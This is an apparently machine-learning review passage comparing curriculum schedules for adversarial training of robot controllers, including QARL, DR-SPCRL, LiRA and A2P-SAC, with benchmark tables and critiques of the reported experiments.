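
The algorithm can estimate $\mathbb{E}_{p'}[J]$ by reweighting the recorded returns, without running new episodes. Suppose there are only two caps, 0.2 and 0.6, each with probability one half, and the controller's average return is 8 under the first and 3 under the second, so its expected return is 5.5. Raising the probability of the stronger cap to 60% would lower the expected return to 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5, which just meets a threshold of 5. Raising it to 75% would give 4.25, so the gate blocks that change. If the return later falls below the threshold, the distribution can move back toward weaker caps. In a training run on the hopper, the cap rose while the return was above 5 and fell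 or stayed level when the return was lower.

Reddi and colleagues' thresholds for raising the cap vary greatly in strictness. On most of their tasks, the reward is at most 1 per step and an episode lasts 500 steps, so the highest possible return is 500. The threshold is only 5 for the hopper and 10 for the walker. These values keep the cap from rising when the controller has collapsed completely, but a controller passes them long before it runs well. After that, the limit on the size of each change to the cap mostly determines how fast it rises. In the quadruped's maze, the reward can reach 5 per step, for a maximum return of 2,500, and the threshold is 2,000, so the adversary can gain strength only once the controller has nearly solved the maze.

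A strict gate carries the opposite risk. If the controller reaches the threshold late or never, training ends before the adversary has used its full budget. The finished controller may then have a good training return but little practice against the disturbances it was supposed to resist.

The gate can use a measure other than return. *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (2026) trains a policy for a robot arm that already has a disturbance observer, control software that estimates outside forces and cancels most of them. The policy has to cancel the rest, and the gate uses an error ratio that measures how well it does so. Training goes back a stage when the ratio exceeds 0.92. This measure is closer to what the schedule is supposed to control, because the arm can follow its path well without any help from the policy if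 the observer cancels enough of the disturbance. The disturbances came from a fixed list (oscillating torques, payloads, friction and sudden impulses), not a learned adversary.

### Raising skill instead of force

Quantal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (QARL), the main method in Reddi and colleagues' paper, keeps the maximum force fixed throughout training and raises the adversary's skill instead. The adversary pushes largely at random at first, then increasingly in the most harmful ways as training goes on.

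A number called the temperature, $\alpha$, controls the randomness. If $h(s,a)$ is the harm that push $a$ is expected to do in state $s$, measured in lost return, the adversary chooses the push with probability

$$\nu(a \mid s) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{h(s,a)}{\alpha}\right)$$

Suppose the adversary can choose between two pushes, one that lowers the controller's return by 1 point and one that lowers it by 2. It picks the more harmful push 52% of the time at a temperature of 10, 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and almost always at 0.1.

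When both sides choose in this way, and each side's probabilities are correct given the other's, they are in a quantal response equilibrium. The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the idea in 1995 to describe people who usually make good choices but sometimes make mistakes, and who make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff. As the temperature goes to zero, the mistakes disappear and the equilibrium becomes the ordinary one.

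The randomness makes the game easier to solve. In the ordinary game, a tiny change in the controller can make a push from the left slightly more harmful than a push from the right, so the adversary's best reply switches from right to left. With a positive temperature, the same change shifts the probabilities of the two pushes only slightly, so the controller has a steadier opponent to learn against.

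QARL uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used learning algorithm that already rewards a policy for being random. A temperature sets the size of this reward. The schedule uses the same gate as before, but with a distribution over temperatures instead of caps. The mean temperature starts at 0.05 and has a target of 0.001. If the gate never closed, the limit on each move would let the distribution reach its target in about a dozen updates. Smaller limits left the adversary too random at the end of training, while larger ones changed its behavior too abruptly for the controller to adapt. After some initial tuning, Reddi and colleagues found that one limit worked for all their tasks.

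The effect of a given temperature depends on the scale of the reward, as the effect of a penalty on force does. Doubling every reward doubles the harm from every push, so the same temperature gives a less random adversary. Whether the adversary in the first stage is completely irrational, as Reddi and colleagues describe it, therefore depends on the task. At a temperature of 0.05, if one push does 0.1 points more harm than another, an adversary that estimates harm correctly picks it about seven times as often.

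### The comparison on 15 tasks

Reddi and colleagues compared the methods on 15 control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with 10 random seeds per task. Besides CAT and RARL, they included MixedNE-LD, which adds random noise to the updates so that training can escape poor solutions. The table gives each method's average change relative to SAC without an adversary.

| Method | What changes during training | Performance | Robustness |
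|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | nothing, full force throughout | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| MixedNE-LD | noise in the updates fades | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| CAT | force rises with the clock | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force-Curriculum | force rises through a gate | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | skill rises through a gate | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Robustness is the average return under altered physics, such as different masses and friction, with no adversary present. Performance appears to be the return against a new adversary trained on the frozen controller. The paper's main plots measure it this way, but the text also describes the other methods as losing nominal performance.

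Neither force ramp did better than RARL on performance. CAT was slightly more robust than RARL, and Force-Curriculum was the only method that was less robust than training with no adversary. QARL was the only method that improved both performance and robustness.

The results for individual tasks are less uniform than these averages. The next table shows four of the tasks. Each cell gives the return against a new adversary, then the average return under altered physics.

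| Task | No adversary | RARL | CAT | Force-Curriculum | QARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, rare reward | 188 / 121 | 47 / 40 | 2 / 111 | 67 / 110 | 203 / 197 |
| Walker | 329 / 239 | 308 / 263 | 282 / 288 | 297 / 266 | 336 / 308 |
| Hopper | 42 / 23 | 40 / 23 | 26 / 23 | 14 / 19 | 46 / 43 |
| Cheetah | 312 / 230 | 316 / 245 | 317 / 219 | 307 / 264 | 340 / 276 |

Under altered physics, Force-Curriculum beat RARL on three of these four tasks and scored almost three times as much on the cart-pole. Its poor average must come mostly from the other 11 tasks. Averaging percentages also gives a lot of weight to tasks with low returns. QARL's gain of 20 points on the hopper counts as 87%, while its gain of 46 points on the cheetah counts as 20%.

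The controllers' behavior differed most clearly in the maze, where a four-legged robot had to reach a goal while the adversary blew wind across part of its path. RARL's controller learned a poor policy that did not solve the task. QARL's learned to anchor one leg to the ground and move toward the goal with the other three. Reddi and colleagues then tested the trained controllers in stronger winds, up to four times the training force. At four times the force, QARL's controller still reached the goal, Force-Curriculum's sometimes did, and the others could not.

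Only QARL and Force-Curriculum use a gate, and the maze is the task with the strict threshold. This fits the idea that a controller should learn the task before the adversary becomes dangerous, whether through force or skill. CAT's controller also had time to practise undisturbed, but its adversary grew stronger after iteration 40 whether or not the controller had learned to cross the maze.

### How much this counts against force ramps

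Reddi and colleagues devised Force-Curriculum themselves and describe it as a heuristic baseline. They used the same thresholds for it as for QARL, but these may not suit it, because the controller's return may fall at a different rate when the adversary gains force than when it gains skill. The paper also lists the same starting and target distributions for both methods, with a mean that falls from 0.05 to 0.001. A falling mean is right for QARL's temperature, but the force in Force-Curriculum is supposed to rise, so that method must have used different or rescaled values.

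Clipping may also have been a handicap. If the current cap is 0.1 and the adversary's network can output anything from −1 to 1, outputs of 0.2 and 0.9 produce the same push, so training provides no basis for choosing between them. The algorithm also stores the clipped forces, so when the cap goes up, the adversary's value network has been trained only on small forces and has to extrapolate to larger ones. Multiplying the network's output by the cap would avoid the first problem, since every output would produce a different push. QARL, by contrast, gives its adversary the full range of force from the first episode.

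This difference also affects what the controller practises. Under QARL, it meets large but badly aimed pushes from the start. Under a force ramp, it first learns to move with almost no disturbance and may settle on a gait that works only in those conditions. Reddi and colleagues did not test whether this explains QARL's advantage. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving the controller random pushes at full force while a learned adversary's cap rises.

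CAT's result is even harder to attribute to its schedule. In this comparison, CAT's adversary used a gradient search to find a harmful action instead of a learned policy, and it acted through the controller's own motors instead of pushing the robot from outside. The cart-pole scores suggest that CAT's controllers also faced a different attack in the final test. They averaged 111 under altered physics, so they had learned the task, but only 2 against an adversary. Controllers trained without an adversary scored 188 against one. A tiny push on the pole is unlikely to have done so much more harm to the controllers that had trained with disturbances, but an adversary that could interfere with the cart's motor might have.

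To isolate the effect of the schedule, Reddi and colleagues trained QARL both with its gate and with a temperature that fell steadily on a fixed schedule, then tested both versions under altered physics. The gated version scored 28 on the hopper and 260 on the cheetah, compared with 19 and 233 for the fixed schedule. This favors gates, but QARL had scored 43 and 276 in the main experiment on what appear to be the same tests. On the hopper, the difference between the two experiments is larger than the difference between the two schedules.

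*Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes training with a fixed, high budget as a baseline, specifically to show the instability or over-conservatism that a schedule is meant to prevent. Baselines that a method is supposed to beat rarely get as much tuning as the method, so this comparison may favor the schedule.

### Later comparisons

In *UACER*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-ran three of the methods with QARL's published code, using five seeds on four tasks. They then froze each trained controller and trained a new adversary against it. The table shows the mean return and the spread across runs.

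| Task | RARL | CAT | QARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, rare reward | 107 ± 183 | 0 ± 0 | 111 ± 189 |
| Walker | 258 ± 50 | 229 ± 24 | 254 ± 47 |
| Hopper | 14 ± 16 | 10 ± 10 | 9 ± 8 |
| Cheetah | 268 ± 52 | 193 ± 14 | 293 ± 42 |

CAT scored below RARL on all four tasks, as it had on three of them in the original paper. QARL's lead over RARL almost disappeared. QARL scored higher on two tasks and lower on the other two, and all the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. On the cart-pole, where QARL had originally scored more than four times as high as RARL, the two were about equal. In a later paper from the same group, Wu and colleagues added two easier tasks. CAT again scored below RARL on both, and QARL scored close to RARL.

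The same experiments cast doubt on the claim that a schedule makes training steadier. UACER reports the average drop in a controller's score under altered physics from one evaluation to the next. QARL's average drop was smaller than RARL's on the cart-pole (36% against 56%) but larger on the other three tasks. CAT's was larger than RARL's on three of the four.

Both papers propose their own methods, so QARL is now a baseline that the researchers have reason to beat. Their tables of returns cover only the test with a new adversary, where QARL's original advantage was small, and not the test under altered physics, where its gain was much larger. Neither paper includes Force-Curriculum, so they provide no second measurement of a gated force ramp.

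*Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied the skill ramp to a four-legged robot that has to get past an obstacle steered by the adversary. The ramp again advanced according to the controller's performance. During training, the robot avoided the obstacle more often than one trained with RARL. But each robot faced its own adversary, and a schedule that starts with an unskilled adversary will produce a higher success rate early on even if the controller is no better.

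### Raising how often disturbances occur

A schedule can also make disturbances more frequent while keeping their size constant. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, did this with controllers that could already walk. They first trained each controller without disturbances for 5 million steps on recordings of an expert policy, then continued training in a simulator that sometimes altered the motor commands.

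An alteration multiplies each motor's command by a factor that stays the same within an episode, as if some motors had become weaker and others stronger. The factors can differ from 1 by at most 0.3 on the hopper and half-cheetah and 0.5 on the ant. Before the second phase of training, an evolutionary search, rather than a second policy, found the factors that did the most harm to the original controller. The simulator then applied them with probability $q$. Because the factors were chosen before this phase, the adversary could not adapt as the controller improved.

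Learning to walk first made a large difference. On the ant, controllers that could already walk when they started the second phase scored 91.6 under new harmful alterations, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100. Controllers trained from scratch with the alterations scored 24.0, and only 34.4 when tested without them, so they had barely learned to walk. The comparison favors the first group, which also had an expert's data. Controllers that could already walk but continued training without alterations scored only 32.9 under attack, so training with the alterations was also necessary.

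Ayabe and colleagues compared three rules for $q$. The first keeps it fixed, at 0.5 for the hopper and 0.1 for the other robots. The linear rule raises it by the same amount at every update. The adaptive rule changes it in proportion to the change in the controller's score:

$$q_n = q_{n-1} + \eta\,(\bar{R}_n - \bar{R}_{n-1})$$

Here $\bar{R}_n$ is a smoothed version of the latest test scores, $\eta$ is a step size, and $q$ always stays between 0 and 1. Adding up the changes shows that they cancel except for the first and last scores:

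$$q_n = q_0 + \eta\,(\bar{R}_n - \bar{R}_0)$$

As long as $q$ doesn't reach 0 or 1, it therefore depends only on how much the controller has improved since the start. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and $\eta$ is 1. If the score rises from 0.5 to 0.7, $q$ rises by 0.2, and if the score falls back, so does $q$. Under the adaptive rule, $q$ stops rising when the score does, whereas a threshold gate would keep strengthening the adversary for any controller that scored well enough, even one that had stopped improving. The test episodes also include disturbances at the current frequency, so a sharp rise in $q$ tends to lower the score, which partly reverses the rise.

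Ayabe and colleagues support the rule with a simple bound. Suppose raising $q$ by one unit lowers the controller's return by at most $L$ points, and the latest round of training gained $\Delta J$ points. Then raising $q$ by at most $\Delta J / L$ can't leave the expected return lower than it was before that round. For example, if the controller has gained 2 points and $L$ is 40, $q$ can safely rise by 0.05. The linear rule doesn't reduce its step to stay within this limit when learning slows down. The adaptive rule would stay within it if the measured improvement were exact and $\eta$ were no more than $1/L$, but $L$ is unknown for these robots, and the step sizes came from experiments. The bound also applies only to return with disturbances at the current frequency, not to return without disturbances.

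For a fair comparison, Ayabe and colleagues set the linear rule's final value so that disturbances were equally frequent on average under both schedules. Each cell below gives the score without disturbance, then the score under harmful alterations.

| Robot | Fixed, 1 million steps | Linear, 1 million | Linear, 3 million | Adaptive, 1 million | Adaptive, 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 84.3 / 83.5 | 95.1 / 30.7 | 76.5 / 79.1 | 100.2 / 87.9 | 97.5 / 81.5 |
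| Half-cheetah | 89.7 / 55.3 | 91.7 / 58.7 | 88.7 / 76.4 | 89.0 / 63.4 | 93.0 / 75.1 |
| Ant | 130.0 / 91.6 | 125.0 / 84.6 | 123.7 / 117.7 | 124.8 / 98.2 | 130.8 / 118.5 |

After 3 million steps, the two schedules were about equally robust, but the adaptive one had kept more of the return without disturbance on all three robots. Ayabe and colleagues attribute the linear rule's losses to the stored experience from which the controller learns. As $q$ rises, episodes with disturbances displace undisturbed ones, and the controller gradually loses earlier skills. Consistent with this explanation, raising the linear rule's maximum improved the score under attack and lowered the score without disturbance on every robot.

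However, the adaptive rule's advantage on the hopper depends on when training stops. At 2 million steps, its score without disturbance had dropped to 75.0, below the linear rule's 86.8, before it recovered to 97.5. At 1 million steps, the adaptive rule did better than a fixed frequency under attack on all three robots, though slightly worse without disturbance on the half-cheetah and the ant. There are no fixed-frequency results beyond that point, so it is unclear whether a fixed frequency would have caught up with longer training.

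The size of the disturbance can follow performance in a similar way. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) gives the adversary an adjustable share of influence over the controller's actions, and ordinary training is the special case where that share is zero. But all of these rules still require the designer to choose a threshold, a step size or a final cap. Song and Schneider (2022) note in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Genetic Curriculum* that adversarial methods often need an expert to keep the adversary from becoming too difficult. A performance-based schedule automates only part of that work.

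## Letting the controller's own estimates set the budget

A performance gate needs a return threshold, which the designer may set too low or too high. Several methods control the adversary's budget using other numbers that the learning algorithm produces as it trains, such as estimates of future return and the errors in those estimates. Ideally, before the budget goes up, such a number indicates how much a stronger adversary would lower the controller's return.

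### The marginal cost of robustness

*Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* introduces a method called DR-SPCRL, which schedules the radius of an uncertainty set. After each action, the nominal model $P_0$ gives a probability for every possible next state. The set contains every alternative distribution $p$ whose Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $P_0$ is at most $\epsilon$:

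$$\sum_{s'} p(s') \ln \frac{p(s')}{P_0(s')} \le \epsilon$$

Suppose a robot has a 90% chance of reaching a good state, with an expected return of 10, and a 10% chance of reaching a bad state, with an expected return of 0. Its overall expected return is 9. An adversary limited by a KL radius can make the bad state more likely, and the table shows the most harm it can do.

| Radius | Chance of the bad state | Expected return | Marginal cost $\beta$ |
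|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14.5% | 8.55 | 23.6 |
| 0.1 | 25.7% | 7.43 | 8.8 |
| 1 | 69% | 3.1 | 3.3 |

The marginal cost is the rate at which the expected return falls as the radius grows. At a radius of 0.1, for example, adding another 0.01 lowers the robot's expected return by about 0.09. DR-SPCRL has a target radius of 1, which allows an adversary strong enough to raise a 10% risk to 69% at every step.

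No second policy plays this adversary. DR-SPCRL computes the worst case by duality, which replaces the search over all altered distributions with a search over a single number, the dual variable $\beta$:

$$\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{p}[V] = \max_{\beta > 0}\left\{ -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\!\left[e^{-V/\beta}\right] - \beta\epsilon \right\}$$

Here $V$ is the expected return from the next state. In the example with a radius of 0.1, the best $\beta$ is 8.8. The logarithmic term is then 8.3, and subtracting $\beta\epsilon$, which is 0.9, gives the 7.4 in the table.

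The same formula shows why $\beta$ is the marginal loss from a larger radius. The radius appears only in $-\beta\epsilon$, so a small increase in $\epsilon$ lowers the result by $\beta$ times that increase. The best $\beta$ also shifts slightly, but this has no first-order effect because the expression is already at its maximum in $\beta$ (the envelope theorem). The dual variable $\beta$ also acts as a penalty coefficient, as in H-infinity control. An adversary penalized by $\beta$ per unit of divergence would choose exactly the radius $\epsilon$.

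A larger radius also makes every later step worse. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weights on these steps add up to 0.99 / 0.01 = 99, so each unit of radius lowers the worst-case return by 99 times the average $\beta$.

During training, the controller acts in the ordinary simulator, without disturbances. Its robustness comes entirely from the lower estimates of future return, so results from DR-SPCRL are only indirect evidence about learned adversaries. A designer who wanted the same signal for a force adversary could estimate it by comparing the controller's returns under two slightly different caps.

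### Where the budget comes to rest

DR-SPCRL looks for the radius that maximizes the worst-case return minus a penalty of $\alpha(\epsilon - \epsilon^*)^2$ for being away from the target $\epsilon^*$. The number $\alpha$ is the pacing parameter. After each round of training, the radius moves by a small step:

$$\epsilon_{t+1} = \epsilon_t + \lambda\left[\,2\alpha(\epsilon^* - \epsilon_t) - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar\beta\,\right]$$

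where $\lambda$ is the step size, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $\bar\beta$ the average dual variable over a sample of recorded steps. The distance from the target pulls the radius up, and the cost of robustness pushes it down. The algorithm keeps the result between zero and the target.

The radius stops moving when the two balance, which happens at a distance from the target of

$$\epsilon^* - \epsilon = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{\bar\beta}{2\alpha}$$

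With a discount factor of 0.99, an average $\beta$ of 0.01 and a pacing parameter of 1, the gap is 99 × 0.01 / 2 = 0.495, so a schedule with a target of 1 settles at 0.505, however long training continues. At that radius an adversary could raise a 10% risk to about 50%, compared with 69% at the target radius. If the average $\beta$ stayed above about 0.02, the radius would stay at zero. Because $\beta$ has the same units as the return, multiplying every reward by ten would also multiply the gap by ten, unless the designer raised $\alpha$.

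The paper's convergence theorem reflects this gap. It bounds the difference between the controller's worst-case return at the target radius and at the radius where training ended. Part of the bound shrinks with more training, but the rest is a floor:

$$\frac{1}{2\alpha}\left(\frac{\gamma\bar\beta}{1-\gamma}\right)^2\left(1 + \frac{L}{2\alpha}\right)$$

The constant $L$ limits how quickly the marginal cost can change. With the numbers above and $L$ close to zero, the floor is the marginal cost (0.99) times the gap (0.495), which gives 0.49. That is small for a robot whose return is in the hundreds. But the theorem compares one controller at two radii, so it doesn't show how much better a controller trained all the way to the target would have been.

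This calculation treats $\beta$ as constant, but $\beta$ also depends on the radius. In the example, it is seven times as large at a radius of 0.01 as at 1, and it grows without limit as the radius approaches zero. The downward push is therefore strongest at the start, when the budget is smallest, and a schedule that begins too close to zero could stay there.

The opposite happens in a deterministic simulator, where an adversary limited by KL or chi-squared divergence can't change anything. The exact $\beta$ there is zero, and each update closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, as a preset schedule would. The test robots run in MuJoCo, where the nominal physics is deterministic. Yet the neural network that DR-SPCRL uses to estimate $\beta$ evidently did not always output zero, because training with a large fixed radius gave very different results from ordinary training. The network may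 therefore have estimated something other than the true marginal cost.

### How the self-paced budget performed

The researchers trained controllers for four simulated robots with three standard learning algorithms, using five random seeds each. They then added noise to the observations, replaced some actions with random ones or rescaled the physical parameters. The table gives the hopper's average return with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a successor to the algorithm used in RARL.

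| Training | 10% random actions | 50% random actions | Physics within ±10% | Physics within ±50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robustness | 789.5 | 248.3 | 1082.6 | 415.7 |
| Fixed, high radius | 352.8 | 64.5 | 528.6 | 266.5 |
| Linear ramp | 716.5 | 181.6 | 894.1 | 412.8 |
| Random radius | 342.8 | 131.0 | 540.0 | 312.8 |
| Radius rises at a plateau | 795.5 | 276.0 | 1012.3 | 447.0 |
| Self-paced (DR-SPCRL) | 962.5 | 291.5 | 1280.3 | 473.6 |

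The self-paced controllers did best in all four columns. On this robot, the fixed radius and the linear ramp did worse than training with no robustness. The plateau rule also uses the learner's estimates, raising the radius only when the estimated worst-case return has stopped improving. It came second in three of the four columns.

Averaged over all disturbances, DR-SPCRL's returns were 24.1% higher than the second-best method's. It was first or second in 154 of 180 comparisons. The exceptions include the hopper trained with a different algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). There, choosing the radius at random gave higher returns than DR-SPCRL at all five levels of altered physics (1216.6 against 992.7 at the mildest).

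None of these tests uses an adversary that looks for the controller's weak points. They show that the controllers cope well with random disturbances, but not whether they can withstand the worst case at a radius of 1. The results also don't separate the benefit of the radius schedule from the benefit of ending at a smaller radius. If the radius settled well below 1, a fixed radius at that lower value might have done as well. Changing the pacing parameter by a factor of ten made little difference. Since the gap depends directly on this parameter, either the final radius was similar each time or its value mattered little.

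### Choosing a tolerable loss

In *LiRA* (Kobayashi, 2024), the designer specifies a tolerable loss in the accuracy of the robot's predictions, rather than a force or a tolerable loss in the robot's return. LiRA (short for "light-robust adversary") is for robots that learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state and reward. The robot chooses its actions by trying them out in this model, and the adversary applies disturbances that make the model's predictions wrong.

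LiRA trains two versions of the world model. One receives the disturbance $d$ as an input, and the other has to predict without it. The difference in their accuracy shows how much the hidden disturbance hurts, and it should not exceed a tolerance $\rho$:

$$\ln p(s', r \mid s, a, d) - \ln p(s', r \mid s, a) \le \rho$$

Kobayashi used a tolerance of 1.5, so the informed model can assign the actual outcome up to $e^{1.5}$ (about 4.5) times the probability density that the uninformed model assigns.

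A multiplier $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 enforces the limit. When the difference is above the tolerance, $\lambda$ rises towards 1, the adversary gets less reward for spoiling predictions, and a penalty pushes its disturbances back towards mild random noise. When the difference is below the tolerance, $\lambda$ falls and the adversary becomes more aggressive. The designer still sets a maximum disturbance.

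Kobayashi tested LiRA on a simulated worm that must move forward as fast as it can. The controller drives four joints near the head, while the adversary moves two, three or four joints in the tail. The scores below are the total amount by which the return fell short of the best returns under gentle noise, so a score closer to zero is better.

| Tail joints | No adversary | Full-strength adversary | LiRA | Average $\lambda$ |
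|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1044 | −994 | −689 | 0.47 |
| 3 | −768 | −759 | −553 | 0.63 |
| 4 | −556 | −394 | −360 | 0.69 |

Controllers trained without an adversary did well under gentle noise and badly under strong disturbances, while those trained against the full-strength adversary were mediocre under both. LiRA had the best average score each time, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. The same tolerance worked with all three tails, and $\lambda$ adjusted to the difference in the adversary's power. Kobayashi had found that tolerance, 1.5, by searching on the three-joint worm. LiRA therefore still requires tuning, but of a tolerance instead of a force, and the tolerance may transfer more easily.

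Prediction error is also an imperfect measure of harm. If the adversary always pushed the same way in the same state, the uninformed model could learn to predict the push, and the difference would disappear even if the push knocked the robot over.

Kobayashi then trained a real four-legged robot without a simulator. The adversary fed imaginary horizontal forces into the robot's control software, which moved the legs as if something had pushed the body. The forces stayed close to gentle noise for the first 40 minutes of robot time, then grew. In tests with imaginary forces of up to about 150 newtons, roughly the robot's weight, the controller from the 40-minute mark tried to stand still and lost its balance. The controller from the 80-minute mark walked with the push, and its return was 703, compared with 682 for the earlier controller. Extra practice alone could explain part of this small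 gain. The robot also kept its balance when a person pulled it in four directions.

The case for controlling the budget automatically is stronger on real hardware, where a mistake can break the robot. While Kobayashi was debugging the system, an excessive disturbance tipped the robot over and damaged its frame.

### Comparing the two sides' actions

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* adjusts the mixing weight that Tessler and colleagues had kept fixed. Its method, A2P-SAC, measures the distance $d$ between the action that the controller wants and the one that the adversary wants, and compares it with a running average $\bar d$. The weight $w$ then changes by

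$$w_j = w_{j-1} + c\,\mathrm{sgn}(\bar d - d)\,\sigma(|\bar d - d|)$$

where $c$ is a step size and $\sigma$ a function that limits large changes. According to this formula, the adversary gains influence when its action is closer to the controller's than usual and loses influence when it is further away. Since blending shifts the command by $w$ times the distance, the rule should make the size of the disturbance more even. (One sentence in the paper describes the reverse, that the attack should weaken when the actions are close.)

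The paper presents the distance as a measure of relative performance, but the distance includes neither the return nor an estimate of it. Two very different actions may both be harmless, and a small change to a motor command can topple a hopper. The rule also has no target, so if the distance stays around its average, nothing pulls the weight towards any particular level.

In the experiments, the weight started at 0.1, a value found by searching on the hopper. The researchers trained controllers for four robots and tested each on 121 combinations of mass and friction. A2P-SAC did better overall than both ordinary training and a fixed weight, most clearly on the hopper and the walker. Its return during training was close to that of ordinary training, while the fixed weight lowered the return. A2P-SAC also did better than a weight drawn at random in each round.

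Another of the paper's experiments makes it less clear that the adaptive adversary was responsible. The researchers varied how much the running average depends on its past value, and tested the hopper with and without an attack on its observations. The best setting, a dependence of 0.5, gave a return of 3043 without the attack and 2621 with it. A dependence of 1 gave 2972 and 2566, a negligible difference given standard deviations of several hundred. But at 1 the average stays at its starting value of zero, so every distance is above average and the formula reduces the adversary's weight to zero. If the code follows the published formulas, an adversary whose weight fell to zero gave about the same result as one that adapted. The experiment used an attack on observations, so this conclusion may not apply to the tests with altered mass and friction.

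### Matching errors between stages

The drone training in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* uses the temporal-difference (TD) error. This is the gap between the return a value network predicts now and the return it predicts one step later, after counting the reward in between. False observations make these errors larger or change their pattern.

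The adversary changes the drone's observations in the direction that most harms its policy, and its strength rises from 2 to 5 in steps of 0.25. To match the value network's errors between stages, the algorithm sorts a batch of current errors and a batch from the previous stage, pairs them in order and trains the network to reduce the average difference. One passage in the paper describes this difference as the criterion for moving to the next stage, but in the published algorithm the errors don't affect when the strength rises. Sorting also discards the link between an error and the state where it occurred, so two networks can have matching errors in entirely different states.

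The researchers tested the drones against false satellite signals that shift a drone's apparent position, a type of attack they had not used in training. With a constant shift, the adapted drones reached their destination within 500 steps in 99–100% of missions, compared with 20–24% for the best of the other robust methods. A drone trained without an adversary did better than those other methods but much worse than the adapted drones. When the false signals made obstacles seem further away, most drones arrived eventually, and the adapted ones took up to 22% fewer steps than the best robust alternative. The 500-step test doesn't measure safety, because a drone could reach its destination after passing too close to an obstacle.

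Training continued to a strength of 5, but the reported results come from the controller saved at a strength of 4. The researchers chose this final budget by testing the controllers saved at 3, 4 and 5 and keeping the one that avoided other aircraft best. They did not compare this method with the same ramp without error matching, so it is unclear how much the TD errors contributed.

### When the controller struggles

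A budget that falls whenever the controller performs poorly may end up weak where robustness matters most. DR-SPCRL has this problem by design, because its budget settles below the target by an amount proportional to the marginal cost. If errors in the physics harm one robot's performance twice as much as another's, its budget settles twice as far below the target, given the same target and pacing parameter. LiRA also restrained the adversary more on the worms with more vulnerable tails.

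The four-legged robot provides more direct evidence because its $\lambda$ could differ between states. After 80 minutes, $\lambda$ was still close to 1 in a cluster of states where the robot was probably off balance and hard to predict. Kobayashi points out that this makes the adversary less likely to tip the robot over, which is a good reason to limit the adversary on a real machine. In a simulator, where falls do no damage, limiting it would deprive the controller of practice at recovering.

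Lowering the budget can still be the right response to a high marginal cost. Early in training, the controller may just not have learned the task yet, in which case the cost should fall with practice and the budget should rise automatically. If the cost stays high, the disturbance may be too strong for any policy, or training may have stalled. A value estimate doesn't show which, because it describes the current controller and not the best possible one.

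The signal can also fail to reduce the budget when it should. When Kobayashi extended training on the real robot from 80 to 120 minutes, the adversary grew more aggressive and the robot lost its balance more often. The multiplier should have restrained the adversary but rose too slowly. Kobayashi suspects that ordinary experience had displaced the worst cases in the stored data.

A designer using DR-SPCRL could close most of the gap by raising the pacing parameter late in training. With an average $\beta$ of 0.01, raising the parameter from 1 to 10 would reduce the gap from 0.495 to about 0.05. But the adversary would then approach its full strength even if the controller was still performing poorly, which is also the main risk of a clock-based ramp.

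When a controller struggles, Wu and Vorobeychik train it more instead of weakening the adversary. In their video game experiments, the adversary can change each pixel's brightness by up to a budget, measured in units of 1/255 of the full range. Their method is closer to a staged performance gate than to DR-SPCRL, because it uses measured returns instead of value estimates. To pick the best controller at each stage, it scores each candidate by its return without an attack, plus the average of its returns under attack at the current and previous budgets. The score includes return without an attack because controllers that did well on it were more stable in later stages.

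The best controller can skip a later stage if it already exceeds a preset return at that stage's budget. If it misses the required return on every permitted attempt, it still moves up one stage, so the budget never falls or stalls.

The clearest result came from Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. With a budget of 20/255, controllers trained at a fixed budget scored −20.8, and those trained with a plain ramp scored −21.0. The new method scored 21.0 without skipping and 20.9 with it, and both versions did equally well at 25/255. Wu and Vorobeychik note that the best earlier method could tolerate only 5/255. The comparison with the plain ramp isn't quite fair, because the ramp started from an ordinary controller and the new method from one that could already withstand 3/255.

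Moving through every stage did not guarantee robustness at the final budget. In Freeway, where the controller guides a chicken across a road, the version with skipping scored 34.0 without an attack but only 20.8 at 20/255. The extra attempts also lengthened training. Without skipping, Pong took 66 rounds, each as long as the entire training of a fixed-budget controller. Skipping reduced this to about 19 rounds but had a mixed effect on robustness. In BankHeist, it raised the score at the largest budget from 251 to 587 but lowered the score at 10/255 from 989 to 664.

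## Giving the adversary a different budget in different states

Schott and colleagues argue against giving the adversary the same budget everywhere, using the example of a robot that has to cross a narrow bridge. A sideways push that sets the robot back a step or two on open ground would send it over the edge of the bridge. If the budget is low enough for the bridge, the robot learns little from the adversary on open ground, but a budget suited to open ground makes the bridge impossible to cross, however long the robot trains.

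The right budget near the bridge also depends on whether there is another way across. If a detour is nearly as good, strong disturbances near the bridge are useful because the robot learns to take the detour. If the bridge is the only way, the disturbances there have to be weak enough that a robot with a good policy can get across.

### Preserving part of the return

Schott and colleagues limit the adversary by the return that it must leave achievable. Let $Q_0(s,a)$ be the best expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ with no disturbance. Let $Q_w(s,a)$ be the best expected return against the strongest adversary that an outer limit allows. An attack $\xi$ is reward-preserving at level $\alpha$ if, at every state and action,

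$$Q_\xi(s,a) \ge Q_w(s,a) + \alpha\left[Q_0(s,a) - Q_w(s,a)\right]$$

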